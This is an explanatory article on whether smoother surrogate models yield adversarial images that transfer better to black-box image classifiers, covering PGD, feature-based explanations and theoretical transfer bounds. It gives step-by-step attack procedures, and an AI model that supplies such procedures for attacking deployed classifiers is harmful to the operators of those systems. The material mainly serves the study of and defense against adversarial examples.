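# The smooth-surrogate hypothesis: do smoother models produce adversarial examples that transfer better?

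## Transfer attacks and the features they exploit

The smooth-surrogate hypothesis belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can deliberately make trained models fail. Attackers who cannot see inside an image classifier can craft a misleading image on a model of their own, called a surrogate, and hope that it fools the classifier too. The hypothesis is about which surrogate they should use. Nearly all of the evidence comes from neural networks that classify photographs. Most of the photographs come from CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 tiny colour images in ten classes, and ImageNet, a far larger public collection whose standard version has 1,000 classes.

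### Crafting a misleading image

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed enough to make a classifier put it in the wrong class, but so slightly that a person barely notices. To make one, the attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image to increase the loss, which training reduces by adjusting the weights. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ depends on the weights $\theta$, the image $x$ (a long list of colour values) and its true class $y$, and it is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a picture of a cat, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6.

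The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest. It has one entry for each colour value, positive where increasing that value would raise the loss and negative where decreasing it would. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. Most studies cap the change to any single colour value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each one change by at most 8 levels. Other studies cap the Euclidean length of the whole change (the $\ell_2$ norm), and budgets in the two norms are not directly comparable.

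The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), spends the whole budget in one step: it adds $\varepsilon$ to every colour value with a positive gradient and subtracts $\varepsilon$ where the gradient is negative. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for a multi-step version, projected gradient descent (PGD), as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. Its update is

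$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the projection back into the budget. In practice the attacker proceeds as follows.

1. Start at the clean image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image $x^t$.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each colour value up or down by $\alpha$.
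4. Pull any value that has moved further than $\varepsilon$ from its original back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

With a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2, a colour value of 120 rises to 122, 124, 126 and 128 if the gradient stays positive, and the projection then holds it at 128. In many papers, the procedure starts at the clean image and is called iterative FGSM or the basic iterative method. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as still the standard benchmark attack.

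Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image. The final losses were close together, but the final images were far apart, in directions almost at right angles to each other. Many perturbations therefore fool a given network about equally well, and we can't tell from that network's loss alone which of them would fool a different one.

### Surrogate, target and success rate

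PGD needs the gradient, and therefore the weights, which the attacker does not have in a black-box attack. A transfer attack instead runs PGD on a surrogate model that the attacker can inspect, then sends the resulting adversarial example to the target model. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, study the strictest setting, in which the attacker neither knows the target's architecture nor sees any of its outputs. Even in this setting, researchers usually make the generous assumption that the attacker can train the surrogate on the same data as the target.

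An attack loses much of its strength when it transfers to another model. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255. Images made with iterative FGSM on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fooled that model 99.6% of the time. They fooled VGG-16, also a convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and ViT, a vision transformer with a very different architecture, 7.5% of the time. Single-step FGSM was much weaker against ResNet-50 (49.2%) but stronger against VGG-16 (54.6%) and ViT (11.9%). In this test, the extra steps fitted the perturbation to the surrogate and made it transfer less well. However, *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) found that attacks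 with several steps transferred better than single-step attacks for most pairs of ImageNet networks.

All of these were untargeted attacks, which succeed if the target model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong answer, so the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen class instead of raising it for the true one. Targeted attacks transfer much less well. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, ran a strong 300-step targeted attack on an ordinary ResNet-50, again with a budget of 16/255, and reached the chosen class on VGG-16 for 40.0% of images and on ViT for 3.9%. A targeted success is also more informative, because it suggests that both networks associate the same patterns with the same class, whereas an untargeted success may only show that the target is easy to fool.

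Papers compute the transfer success rate in different ways. Suppose an attacker perturbs 100 images. Before the attack, the surrogate classifies all of them correctly and the target misclassifies 10. After the attack, the surrogate misclassifies 80 and the target misclassifies 50. Those 50 are the original 10, of which 8 also fool the surrogate, and 40 new ones, of which 36 also fool the surrogate.

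- Wang and colleagues divide the target's errors by all the adversarial images: 50 of 100, or 50%.
- Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, count only images that fooled the surrogate: 44 of 80, or 55%.
- Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, test only on images that the targets classify correctly to begin with: 40 of 90, or 44%.
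- Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, define a transfer as a case where both models were right on the clean image and both are wrong on the perturbed one: 36 of 100, or 36%.

Results for the same attack thus range from 36% to 55%, so comparisons are safest within a single study. Miller and Vosoughi instead report the target's remaining accuracy, so a lower number in their results means a better attack.

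### Robust and non-robust features

The most influential explanation of why a perturbation tuned to one network can fool another comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They propose that images contain patterns that predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns these fragile patterns along with robust ones.

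Their definitions use two classes, labelled $y = -1$ and $y = +1$. A feature $f$ is any function that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho.$$

It is a robust feature, or more exactly $\gamma$-robustly useful for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

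$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. Suppose $y \cdot f(x)$ averages 0.5 on clean images. If the worst allowed perturbation lowers the average to 0.3, the feature is robust. If it lowers the average to −0.4, the feature points to the wrong class, and an attacker can exploit it. A feature that is robust under a small perturbation budget may not be robust under a larger one.

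Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate robust features from non-robust ones. They started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which had learned from images that PGD kept perturbing against it within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. For each CIFAR-10 training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and changed it by gradient descent over 1,000 steps, until its activations in the robust network's last internal layer nearly matched those of $x$. They gave the new image the label of $x$. Because the starting image was unrelated to that label, only the features that the robust network used should still predict it. These new images form the robust version of CIFAR-10. Repeating the process with an ordinary network gives the non-robust version.

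They then trained fresh networks in the ordinary way on each version and tested them on the original test images, both clean and under attack:

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Attacked, $\ell_2$ budget 0.25 | Attacked, $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust version | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
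| Non-robust version | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on the robust version of the data resisted attacks considerably, though much less than an adversarially trained network does. Vulnerability to attack therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

Ilyas and colleagues built a second pair of datasets to test whether non-robust features are enough on their own. They ran 100 steps of targeted PGD against an ordinary network to push each training image towards another class $t$, then relabelled the image as $t$. To a person, the images look mislabelled, since a picture that still shows a dog might be labelled "cat". In one dataset they chose $t$ at random, and in the other they always used the class after the original one in the list. Networks trained on these datasets scored 63.3% and 43.7% respectively on the original, correctly labelled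 test set, where guessing would score 10%.

The lower figure is more convincing. With random labels, some robust features can leak into the new images and help slightly, as Gabriel Goh showed in a published comment on the paper. With the next-class rule, the robust features consistently indicate the wrong class, so a network that relied on them would do worse than chance on the real test. When the team repeated the next-class construction with a robust network, one whose predictions barely change under small perturbations, accuracy fell to 5.8%.

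Transfer then follows because two networks trained on samples from the same source tend to find the same predictive patterns, including fragile ones, and a perturbation that reverses such a pattern will mislead both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the next-class images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images. Five data points are weak evidence of a correlation, but the result is in the predicted direction.

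The account does not cover every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer, and a network cannot learn to classify from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes may exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons.

### The puzzle and the hypothesis

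Shared features explain why attacks transfer, but not why one surrogate does so much better than another. Wu and colleagues found that multi-step attacks from DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, while attacks in the other direction succeeded only 15.9% of the time. Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it cannot produce this gap by itself. Some of the difference may come from how easy each target is to fool, but the surrogate clearly matters too. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that plain PGD on a robust transformer fooled four ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time on average, and warns that surrogate choice alone can produce high success rates.

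More accurate surrogates produce adversarial examples that transfer better, but only up to a point. A model that has learned more from the data should have more in common with an accurate target. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on LeNet, an old network with 76.9% accuracy, fooled ResNet-20 only 30.8% of the time, against 92.9% for those made on a DenseNet with 94.2% accuracy. Among good models, accuracy is a poor guide to transfer. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, all of their networks were more than 98% accurate, yet examples from a network with two hidden layers fooled a four-layer target 48.3% of the time, compared with 29.0% for examples from a network with eight hidden layers.

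Longer training can also reduce transfer. Miller and Vosoughi saved copies of a ResNet18 as it trained on CIFAR-10 and used each copy to attack a separately trained ResNet18. Iterative FGSM cut the target's accuracy to 22.4% when run on the fully trained surrogate, and to 2.2% when run on the best half-trained copy, even though that copy was a worse classifier. Gubri and colleagues saw transfer peak one or two thirds of the way through training on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it then declined even as the surrogate's test accuracy rose. The success rate levelled off instead of falling only against two vision transformers, both ImageNet targets.

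According to the smooth-surrogate hypothesis, if two surrogates are otherwise alike, the one whose input gradient changes less between nearby images will produce adversarial examples that fool an unseen target more often, given the same attack and perturbation budget. Wu and colleagues gave an early version in 2018, when they argued that local roughness in the surrogate's loss harms transfer. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks against Latent Diffusion Model* (2024) recommends a smooth surrogate over a sharp one for attacks on image generators. For defense, *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) adjusts training settings to make transfer harder, with smoothness as one of the two main factors it considers.

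The hypothesis implies that the later rounds of training made the ResNet18 a better classifier but a worse surrogate than the half-trained version, because they made its gradient rougher. Miller and Vosoughi interpret their result similarly, attributing the advantage of undertrained surrogates partly to a less sharply curved loss, with fewer local peaks where an attack can get stuck.

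## Why a smoother gradient might transfer better

Researchers use "smooth" for at least four properties of a network, and a surrogate can be smooth in one sense but not in others. The smooth-surrogate hypothesis is about how much the input gradient changes between nearby images. Some of the relevant experiments measure or alter a different property, so this section first distinguishes the four.

### Four meanings of "smooth"

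| Property | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Input curvature | $\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2 L(\theta,x,y)\big)$ | How fast the input gradient changes at one image, in the direction where it changes fastest |
| Input gradient size | $\lVert \nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\rVert_2$ | How steeply the loss rises at one image |
| Local variation | $\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[1-\cos(\nabla_x L(x),\nabla_x L(x+\xi))\big]$ | How far the gradient turns, on average, after a random change $\xi$ of a chosen size |
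| Weight sharpness | $\max_{\lVert\nu\rVert\le\rho} L_{\text{train}}(\theta+\nu)-L_{\text{train}}(\theta)$ | How much the training loss can rise when the weights change by up to $\rho$ |

In the first row, $\nabla_x^2 L$ is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one entry of the input gradient changes as one colour value changes. The eigenvalue that is largest in size, whether positive or negative, gives the fastest rate of change in any direction. Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, use a stricter version that covers all images at once. They call a model $\beta$-smooth if

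$$\frac{\lVert \nabla_x L(x_1,y)-\nabla_x L(x_2,y)\rVert_2}{\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert_2}\le\beta$$

for every pair of images and every label. A smaller $\beta$ means a smoother model, and a model with $\beta=0$ has the same gradient everywhere.

Gradient size and curvature can vary independently. A loss that rises steeply in a straight line has a large gradient but no curvature, while the gradient is zero at the top of even a sharp peak. Multiplying the loss by ten makes both ten times larger, but PGD still produces exactly the same image because it uses only the signs of the gradient.

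A network's confidence has a similar effect. In a two-class network whose scores are linear in the image, the gradient is proportional to $1-p$ and the curvature to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class. Both are roughly 100 times smaller when $p$ is 0.999 than when it is 0.9, although the gradient points the same way. Low curvature may therefore reflect only high confidence. Dividing curvature by gradient size gives a fairer comparison between surrogates.

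Curvature is measured at a single point, and local variation over a neighbourhood. This difference matters for networks that use ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The standard forms of ResNet, VGG and DenseNet all use it. The scores of such a network are made up of many linear pieces, so their gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders between pieces. Curvature measured inside a piece does not capture these jumps, but local variation includes them. Strictly speaking, the jumps also mean that no finite $\beta$ exists for these networks.

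Weight sharpness can change while every output stays the same. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a weight $w_1$ and then by a weight $w_2$ computes the same function with weights of 1 and 1 as with weights of 10 and 0.1, so its input gradient and curvature are also the same. But adding 0.05 to $w_2$ raises the output by 5% in the first case and by 50% in the second. Flat weights and smooth input gradients might still be connected, because changing the first layer's weights can alter that layer's output in the same way as changing the image.

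"Flat" can describe the adversarial image as well as the surrogate. In *Transferability Bound Theory*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a prevailing belief that adversarial examples transfer better when the loss around them is flat. They call this questionable because nobody had properly established a theoretical link between flatness and transfer.

### What decides transfer in a single step

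Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explained transfer with a straight-line approximation of the target's loss. Write $F$ for the surrogate, $G$ for the target, and $g_F$ and $g_G$ for their input gradients on the same image. If the attacker takes one step of length $\varepsilon$ along $g_F$, the target's loss changes by

$$L_G(x+\delta)-L_G(x)\;\approx\;\delta\cdot g_G\;=\;\varepsilon\,\lVert g_G\rVert_2\,\cos(g_F,g_G).$$

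Two of the three quantities in their account appear on the right-hand side. The first is the size of the target's input gradient, which determines how much any small perturbation can raise the loss. The second is gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients. With a cosine of 1, the attacker can raise the loss as much as they could using the target's own gradient, and with a cosine of 0 they can't raise it at all. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so steepness alone doesn't make a surrogate better.

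A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.2 between two gradients is therefore far above chance, even though it gives only a fifth of the possible rise in loss.

Their third quantity is the variability of the surrogate's loss,

$$V(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_D\big[L_F(x,y)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_D\big[L_F(x,y)\big]^2,$$

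where $D$ ranges over the training sets that the attacker might have drawn. If the loss at an image depends heavily on the training set, the attacker may climb a peak that exists only in their own copy of the model. Demontis and colleagues argue that simpler surrogates, which training has kept from fitting the data too closely, vary less and so transfer better. A newer theoretical result, from *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2025), points the same way for attacks that use several surrogates at once. Its bound on the transfer error becomes tighter with more, and more diverse, surrogates, and with simpler ones if the surrogates overfit.

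Variability in the loss is measured at one image across the networks that the attacker might have trained, while input curvature is measured across nearby images within one network. Wu and colleagues argue that the two are connected.

### Roughness as noise

Two accurate networks trained for the same task learn roughly the same function, so Wu and colleagues reasoned that the networks' losses should slope in similar directions over larger distances. Each network's loss also has its own small bumps, which depend on the architecture and on randomness in training. The input gradient at any one image reflects both the shared slope and the local bumps, so an attacker who follows it uses part of the perturbation budget on bumps that the target lacks.

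Small bumps can have a large effect on the gradient because a slope depends on height divided by width. Suppose that the "image" has only two colour values, that the target's loss is $L_G=x_1$, and that the surrogate's loss has an additional ripple:

$$L_F=x_1+0.15\,\sin(10\,x_2).$$

The ripple never changes the loss by more than 0.15. At the starting point $(0,0)$, however, it adds $(0,1.5)$ to the shared gradient of $(1,0)$, which makes the surrogate's gradient $(1,1.5)$. The gradient similarity is

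$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+1.5^2}}\approx 0.55,$$

so a single step gains 55% of the possible rise in the target's loss. Cutting the ripple's height to 0.03 reduces its contribution to the gradient from 1.5 to 0.3 and its greatest curvature from 15 to 3. The gradient similarity rises to 0.96. The shared slope has not changed at all, so the whole improvement comes from removing noise. An attacker can also suppress ripples without retraining the surrogate, by averaging the gradient over nearby images.

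A smooth surrogate can still be a bad one. If its loss is $0.2\,x_1+0.98\,x_2$, its gradient is $(0.2,0.98)$ everywhere and its curvature is zero, but its gradient similarity with the target is only 0.2, worse than that of the surrogate with the large ripple. Averaging gradients over nearby images does not help, because they all point in the same wrong direction. Wu and colleagues' argument therefore holds only if the part of the gradient that smoothing removes is mostly peculiar to the surrogate and the part that remains is mostly shared.

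The cosine also matters less for attacks that use only the signs of the gradient, such as FGSM and the usual form of PGD. The gradients $(1,1.5)$ and $(1,0.3)$ have the same signs, so these attacks would take the same first step on both surrogates. A ripple hurts transfer here when it reverses the sign of an entry that matters to the target. If the shared entry is 0.5 and the ripple contributes −0.8, the total is −0.3 and the attacker changes that colour value in the wrong direction. With a ripple one fifth as large, the total is 0.34 and the direction is right.

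With a budget of 1, an attacker who takes several small steps on the large ripple soon reaches its crest, at $x_2\approx0.16$, and from there the gradient points along $x_1$. The best perturbation for the surrogate then gains 99% of the possible rise on the target, compared with 55% for the single step.

A surrogate for photographs can have ripples in many more directions. Suppose that a CIFAR-10 surrogate has a finer ripple, proportional to $\sin(100\,x_i)$, along each of the other 3,071 colour values, and that together they still add a component of length 1.5 to the starting gradient. Even the best perturbation for this surrogate achieves only 81% of the possible rise on the target, because thousands of tiny changes along the rippled directions use up much of the budget. Yet the greatest curvature in any one direction is 2.7, far below the 15 of the single large ripple. The largest eigenvalue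 measures how rough the worst direction is, but not how many directions are rough, so two surrogates with the same largest eigenvalue can differ considerably in how noisy their gradients are.

### A lower bound on transfer

In the ripple example, smoothness affects transfer indirectly, by changing the cosine. Yang and colleagues found that smoothness also matters when the cosine stays fixed. They wanted to defend ensembles, groups of networks that make predictions jointly, by stopping an adversarial example for one member from fooling the others. To do so, they derived lower and upper bounds on how often adversarial examples transfer.

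Their lower bound for a targeted attack needs four quantities besides the budget. Let $p$ be the attack's guaranteed success rate on the surrogate, $r_F$ and $r_G$ the two models' error rates on clean images, and $s$ the lowest gradient similarity between them for any image and label. A transfer counts if both models classify the clean image correctly and both assign the perturbed image to the attacker's chosen class $t$. Then, for two $\beta$-smooth models and an $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$,

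$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ge p-(r_F+r_G)-\frac{\varepsilon(2-p)+p\,c_F}{c_G+\varepsilon}-\frac{\varepsilon p}{c_G+\varepsilon}\sqrt{2-2s},$$

where

$$c_F=\max_x\frac{\min_y L_F(x+\delta,y)-L_F(x,t)+\beta\varepsilon^2/2}{\lVert\nabla_xL_F(x,t)\rVert_2},$$

$$c_G=\min_x\frac{\min_y L_G(x+\delta,y)-L_G(x,t)-\beta\varepsilon^2/2}{\lVert\nabla_xL_G(x,t)\rVert_2}.$$

A larger $\beta$ raises $c_F$ and lowers $c_G$, and both changes reduce the guaranteed rate. But the same $\beta$ covers both models, so the formula cannot separate the effect of a smooth surrogate from that of a smooth target.

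Zhang and colleagues restated the result with a separate limit on curvature for each model, $\sigma_F$ for the surrogate and $\sigma_G$ for the target. They also took $s$ over the data distribution instead of all possible inputs. Their version covers untargeted attacks.

1. The attack fools the surrogate when it raises the loss for the true class to at least the loss for some other class.
2. The straight-line estimate of the surrogate's new loss, $L_F(x)+\delta\cdot g_F$, is wrong by at most $\sigma_F\varepsilon^2/2$.
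3. A perturbation that fools the surrogate must therefore reach at least some distance $c_F$ along the direction of $g_F$. The rougher the surrogate, the more of its rise in loss could have come from curvature, and the smaller this guaranteed distance becomes.
4. Arrows of length 1 along $g_F$ and $g_G$ have tips at most $\sqrt{2-2s}$ apart. The perturbation therefore reaches at least $c_F-\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2s}$ along the direction of $g_G$.
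5. A perturbation that reaches a distance $c_G$ along $g_G$ is certain to fool the target. A rougher target has a larger $c_G$, because its curvature might work against the attacker.
6. Averaging over images turns these distances into a probability, after subtracting the cases where the attack fails on the surrogate or where either model misclassifies the clean image.

The result is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ge p-(r_F+r_G)-\frac{\varepsilon(2-p)-p\,c_F}{\varepsilon-c_G}-\frac{\varepsilon p}{\varepsilon-c_G}\sqrt{2-2s},$$

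with

$$c_F=\min_{x}\frac{m_F-L_F(x,y)-\sigma_F\varepsilon^2/2}{\lVert\nabla_xL_F(x,y)\rVert_2},\qquad c_G=\max_{x}\frac{m_G-L_G(x,y)+\sigma_G\varepsilon^2/2}{\lVert\nabla_xL_G(x,y)\rVert_2}.$$

Here $m_F$ and $m_G$ are each model's lowest loss for any wrong class on the perturbed image, and the formula requires $c_G<\varepsilon$.

The first term, $p$, is larger when the attack fools the surrogate more reliably, and the second penalizes inaccurate models. The third compares how far the perturbation must have gone on the surrogate with how far it needs to go on the target. The last penalizes gradients that point in different directions, and it disappears when $s=1$.

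Suppose that the budget is 1, the attack always fools the surrogate, both models misclassify 5% of clean images, $c_F$ is 0.8 and $c_G$ is 0.3. The guaranteed transfer rate is then:

- 61% if the two gradients always point the same way;
- 33% if they do, but a rougher surrogate lowers $c_F$ to 0.6;
- 21% if $c_F$ is still 0.8 but the lowest gradient similarity is 0.96;
- below zero, and so no guarantee at all, if the lowest gradient similarity is 0.9.

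The formula divides curvature by gradient size, so multiplying a model's loss by ten leaves the guarantee unchanged, as it should. The formula also implies that roughness should matter more when the attacker can make larger changes, because doubling the budget $\varepsilon$ doubles the distance a perturbation can cover but quadruples the allowance for curvature.

The latest version of Zhang and colleagues' paper corrects step 6 of the proof. An earlier version applied Markov's inequality, which requires a nonnegative quantity, to a distance along the gradient that can be negative. The corrected proof derives the same inequality directly from the fact that this distance lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The final inequality still contains $c_F$, so the bound does depend on the surrogate's smoothness. If nothing else changes, lowering $\sigma_F$ raises $c_F$ and with it the guaranteed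 rate.

### How much the bound can establish

The guarantee is very weak, even in the easiest case. Suppose the surrogate and the target are the same network, so every image that fools one also fools the other. Their gradients are identical, and the last term vanishes. But $c_F$ is the smallest value over all images minus an allowance for curvature, and $c_G$ is the largest value of the same quantity plus that allowance. So $c_F\le c_G$, and the third term is at least $p$. The guaranteed rate is then no higher than $-(r_F+r_G)$, although the true rate could be close to 100%. Yang and colleagues' version has the same weakness.

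The guarantee is above zero only if $c_F$ exceeds $c_G$, which means the surrogate's easiest image must require a larger perturbation than the target's hardest one. Few realistic pairs of models are likely to meet that condition. Yang and colleagues summarize their bound as $C-k\sqrt{1-s}$ and describe $C$ and $k$ as positive constants, but $C$ cannot be positive when the two models are identical.

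Even a guarantee well above zero would not be enough to determine which surrogate is better, because a lower bound limits only how bad the result can be. A surrogate with a guaranteed rate of 20% might transfer 80% of the time, while a smoother one with a guaranteed rate of 33% transfers 40% of the time. The theorem also holds every other term fixed, whereas training a smoother surrogate usually changes its accuracy, its gradient size and its similarity to the target. Zhang and colleagues address this problem by treating smoothness and gradient similarity as goals that can conflict and examining how each training method affects both.

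The bound identifies a plausible mechanism separate from the noise Wu and colleagues describe. The attacker's cosine compares the two models' gradients only at the clean image, but the perturbed image lies some distance away. If both models are smooth, their gradients at the clean image still predict well how their losses change over that whole distance.

The same mechanism can work against the attacker, which is why Yang and colleagues used smoothness as a defense. They argue that dissimilar gradients alone do not prevent transfer. Two classifiers' decision boundaries can zigzag so that they stay very close together but meet at right angles almost everywhere, and a perturbation that crosses one will usually cross the other. Smoothness rules out such zigzags. The team trained ensembles on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 so that the members had both smooth losses and dissimilar gradients. Adversarial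 examples transferred less between the members, and both smoothness and gradient dissimilarity contributed to the ensembles' robustness. On this account, a smoother surrogate is better for the attacker when its gradient already resembles the target's, and may be worse when it does not.

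## Are robust features smoother than non-robust ones?

Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer by the features that networks share, while the smooth-surrogate hypothesis is about gradients. The two would be connected if robust features were smoother than non-robust ones, because a surrogate that relies on robust features should then have a steadier input gradient. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write that adversarially trained surrogates help because "robust features are known to be smoother than non-robust features". Their own comparison of surrogates measures accuracy, interpretability and similarity to the target, but not smoothness. Microsoft's *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning* makes the looser claim that robust networks learn representations with "better-behaved" gradients.

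Intuitively, robust features should be smoother than non-robust ones. A robust feature still predicts the class after any perturbation within the budget, so it seems that it can't change much among the images the budget allows. Its slope should then be small and steady.

Neither step follows from the definition of a robust feature. The definition limits how far a feature can move towards the wrong class on average, but not how far it can move towards the right one. Even a strict limit on the total change would not limit the slope at each point.

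### Two counterexamples

Two features, each computed from a single number, illustrate the problem. The steep feature is $100u$, where $u=0.01$ for images of one class and $u=-0.01$ for images of the other. The rippled feature is $x+0.05\sin(200x)$, where $x=1$ for one class and $x=-1$ for the other. The attacker can change the number by up to 0.03, about 8/255 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

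| | Steep feature | Rippled feature |
|---|---|---|
| Value for the positive class | 1 | 0.96 |
| Lowest value after a change of 0.03 | −2 | 0.93 |
| Slope | 100 everywhere | Between −9 and 11 |
| Largest curvature | 0 | 2,000 |

The steep feature is as smooth as a feature can be, yet the attacker easily reverses its sign because the two classes are only 0.02 apart, and a feature that separates them has to rise steeply. The rippled feature keeps its sign under the same attack, but its slope is negative at about 47% of points, and an attacker who follows the slope from one of those points starts in the wrong direction. Robustness restricts the feature's average slope between 0.97 and 1.03, which is only about 0.8.

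A steep linear feature can still give the loss high curvature. Suppose a two-class network uses the feature directly as its score, the log-odds of the positive class. The curvature of the cross-entropy loss is then $p(1-p)$ times the square of the feature's slope, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the positive class. At a feature value of 1, $p$ is about 0.73, so a slope of 100 gives a curvature of about 2,000, while a slope of 1 gives about 0.2.

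A network that relies on steep, fragile features may well look rougher by the largest-eigenvalue measure than one that relies on robust features. But in this example the curvature changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so PGD takes the same steps as it would on a loss with no curvature.

### When the argument does work

The intuitive argument is sound if the loss is close to a quadratic function over the whole budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, studied this case. Let $g$ be the input gradient, $\lambda$ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, $v$ the direction of that eigenvalue, and $c$ the rise in loss that would change the prediction. They proved that the shortest perturbation that fools the network, $r^*$, satisfies

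$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lambda}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\lambda c}{\lVert g\rVert^2}}-1\right)\le\lVert r^*\rVert\le\frac{|g\cdot v|}{\lambda}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\lambda c}{(g\cdot v)^2}}-1\right).$$

With $\lVert g\rVert=1$ and $c=1$, the lower bound is close to 1 when the curvature $\lambda$ is tiny, 0.73 when $\lambda=1$ and 0.5 when $\lambda=4$. Curvature therefore brings the nearest adversarial example closer. Steepness does too. With almost no curvature, doubling the gradient also cuts the lower bound from 1 to 0.5, which is why the steep feature is fragile despite having no curvature.

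The result also helps resolve an apparent contradiction with an earlier hypothesis, which blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear and which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set out to challenge. A steep linear function is easy to attack, but adding upward curvature to the loss makes it even easier.

Rearranging the upper bound gives a limit in the direction that the claim about robust features needs:

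$$\lambda\le\frac{2c}{\lVert r^*\rVert^2}.$$

If a network is close to quadratic and no perturbation shorter than some distance fools it, its curvature can't exceed a limit that falls to a quarter when that distance doubles. The rippled feature can exceed this limit because it is far from quadratic. An attacker must change $x$ by about 0.97 to flip its sign, which gives a limit of about 2, but its curvature reaches 2,000. The claim therefore depends on whether trained networks contain many fine ripples that are too shallow to change a prediction, which the definition of a robust feature doesn't determine.

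### How adversarial training penalizes curvature

Zhang and colleagues give a reason to expect smoothness from adversarial training in particular. Their derivation starts by splitting the loss on the worst perturbed image into the loss on the clean image and the extra loss that the attacker adds:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)=L(x)+\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)-L(x)\Big].$$

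A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there, turns the change in loss into

$$L(x+\delta)-L(x)=g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+O(\lVert\delta\rVert^3),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian. Zhang and colleagues then assume that the clean image is a local minimum of the loss. The gradient $g$ is zero there, so the first term disappears, and the worst perturbation points in the direction of greatest curvature. The extra loss becomes

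$$\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}(H)\,\varepsilon^2+O(\varepsilon^3).$$

Training has to reduce the largest eigenvalue to keep this small, and doubling the perturbation budget used in training quadruples the penalty on curvature.

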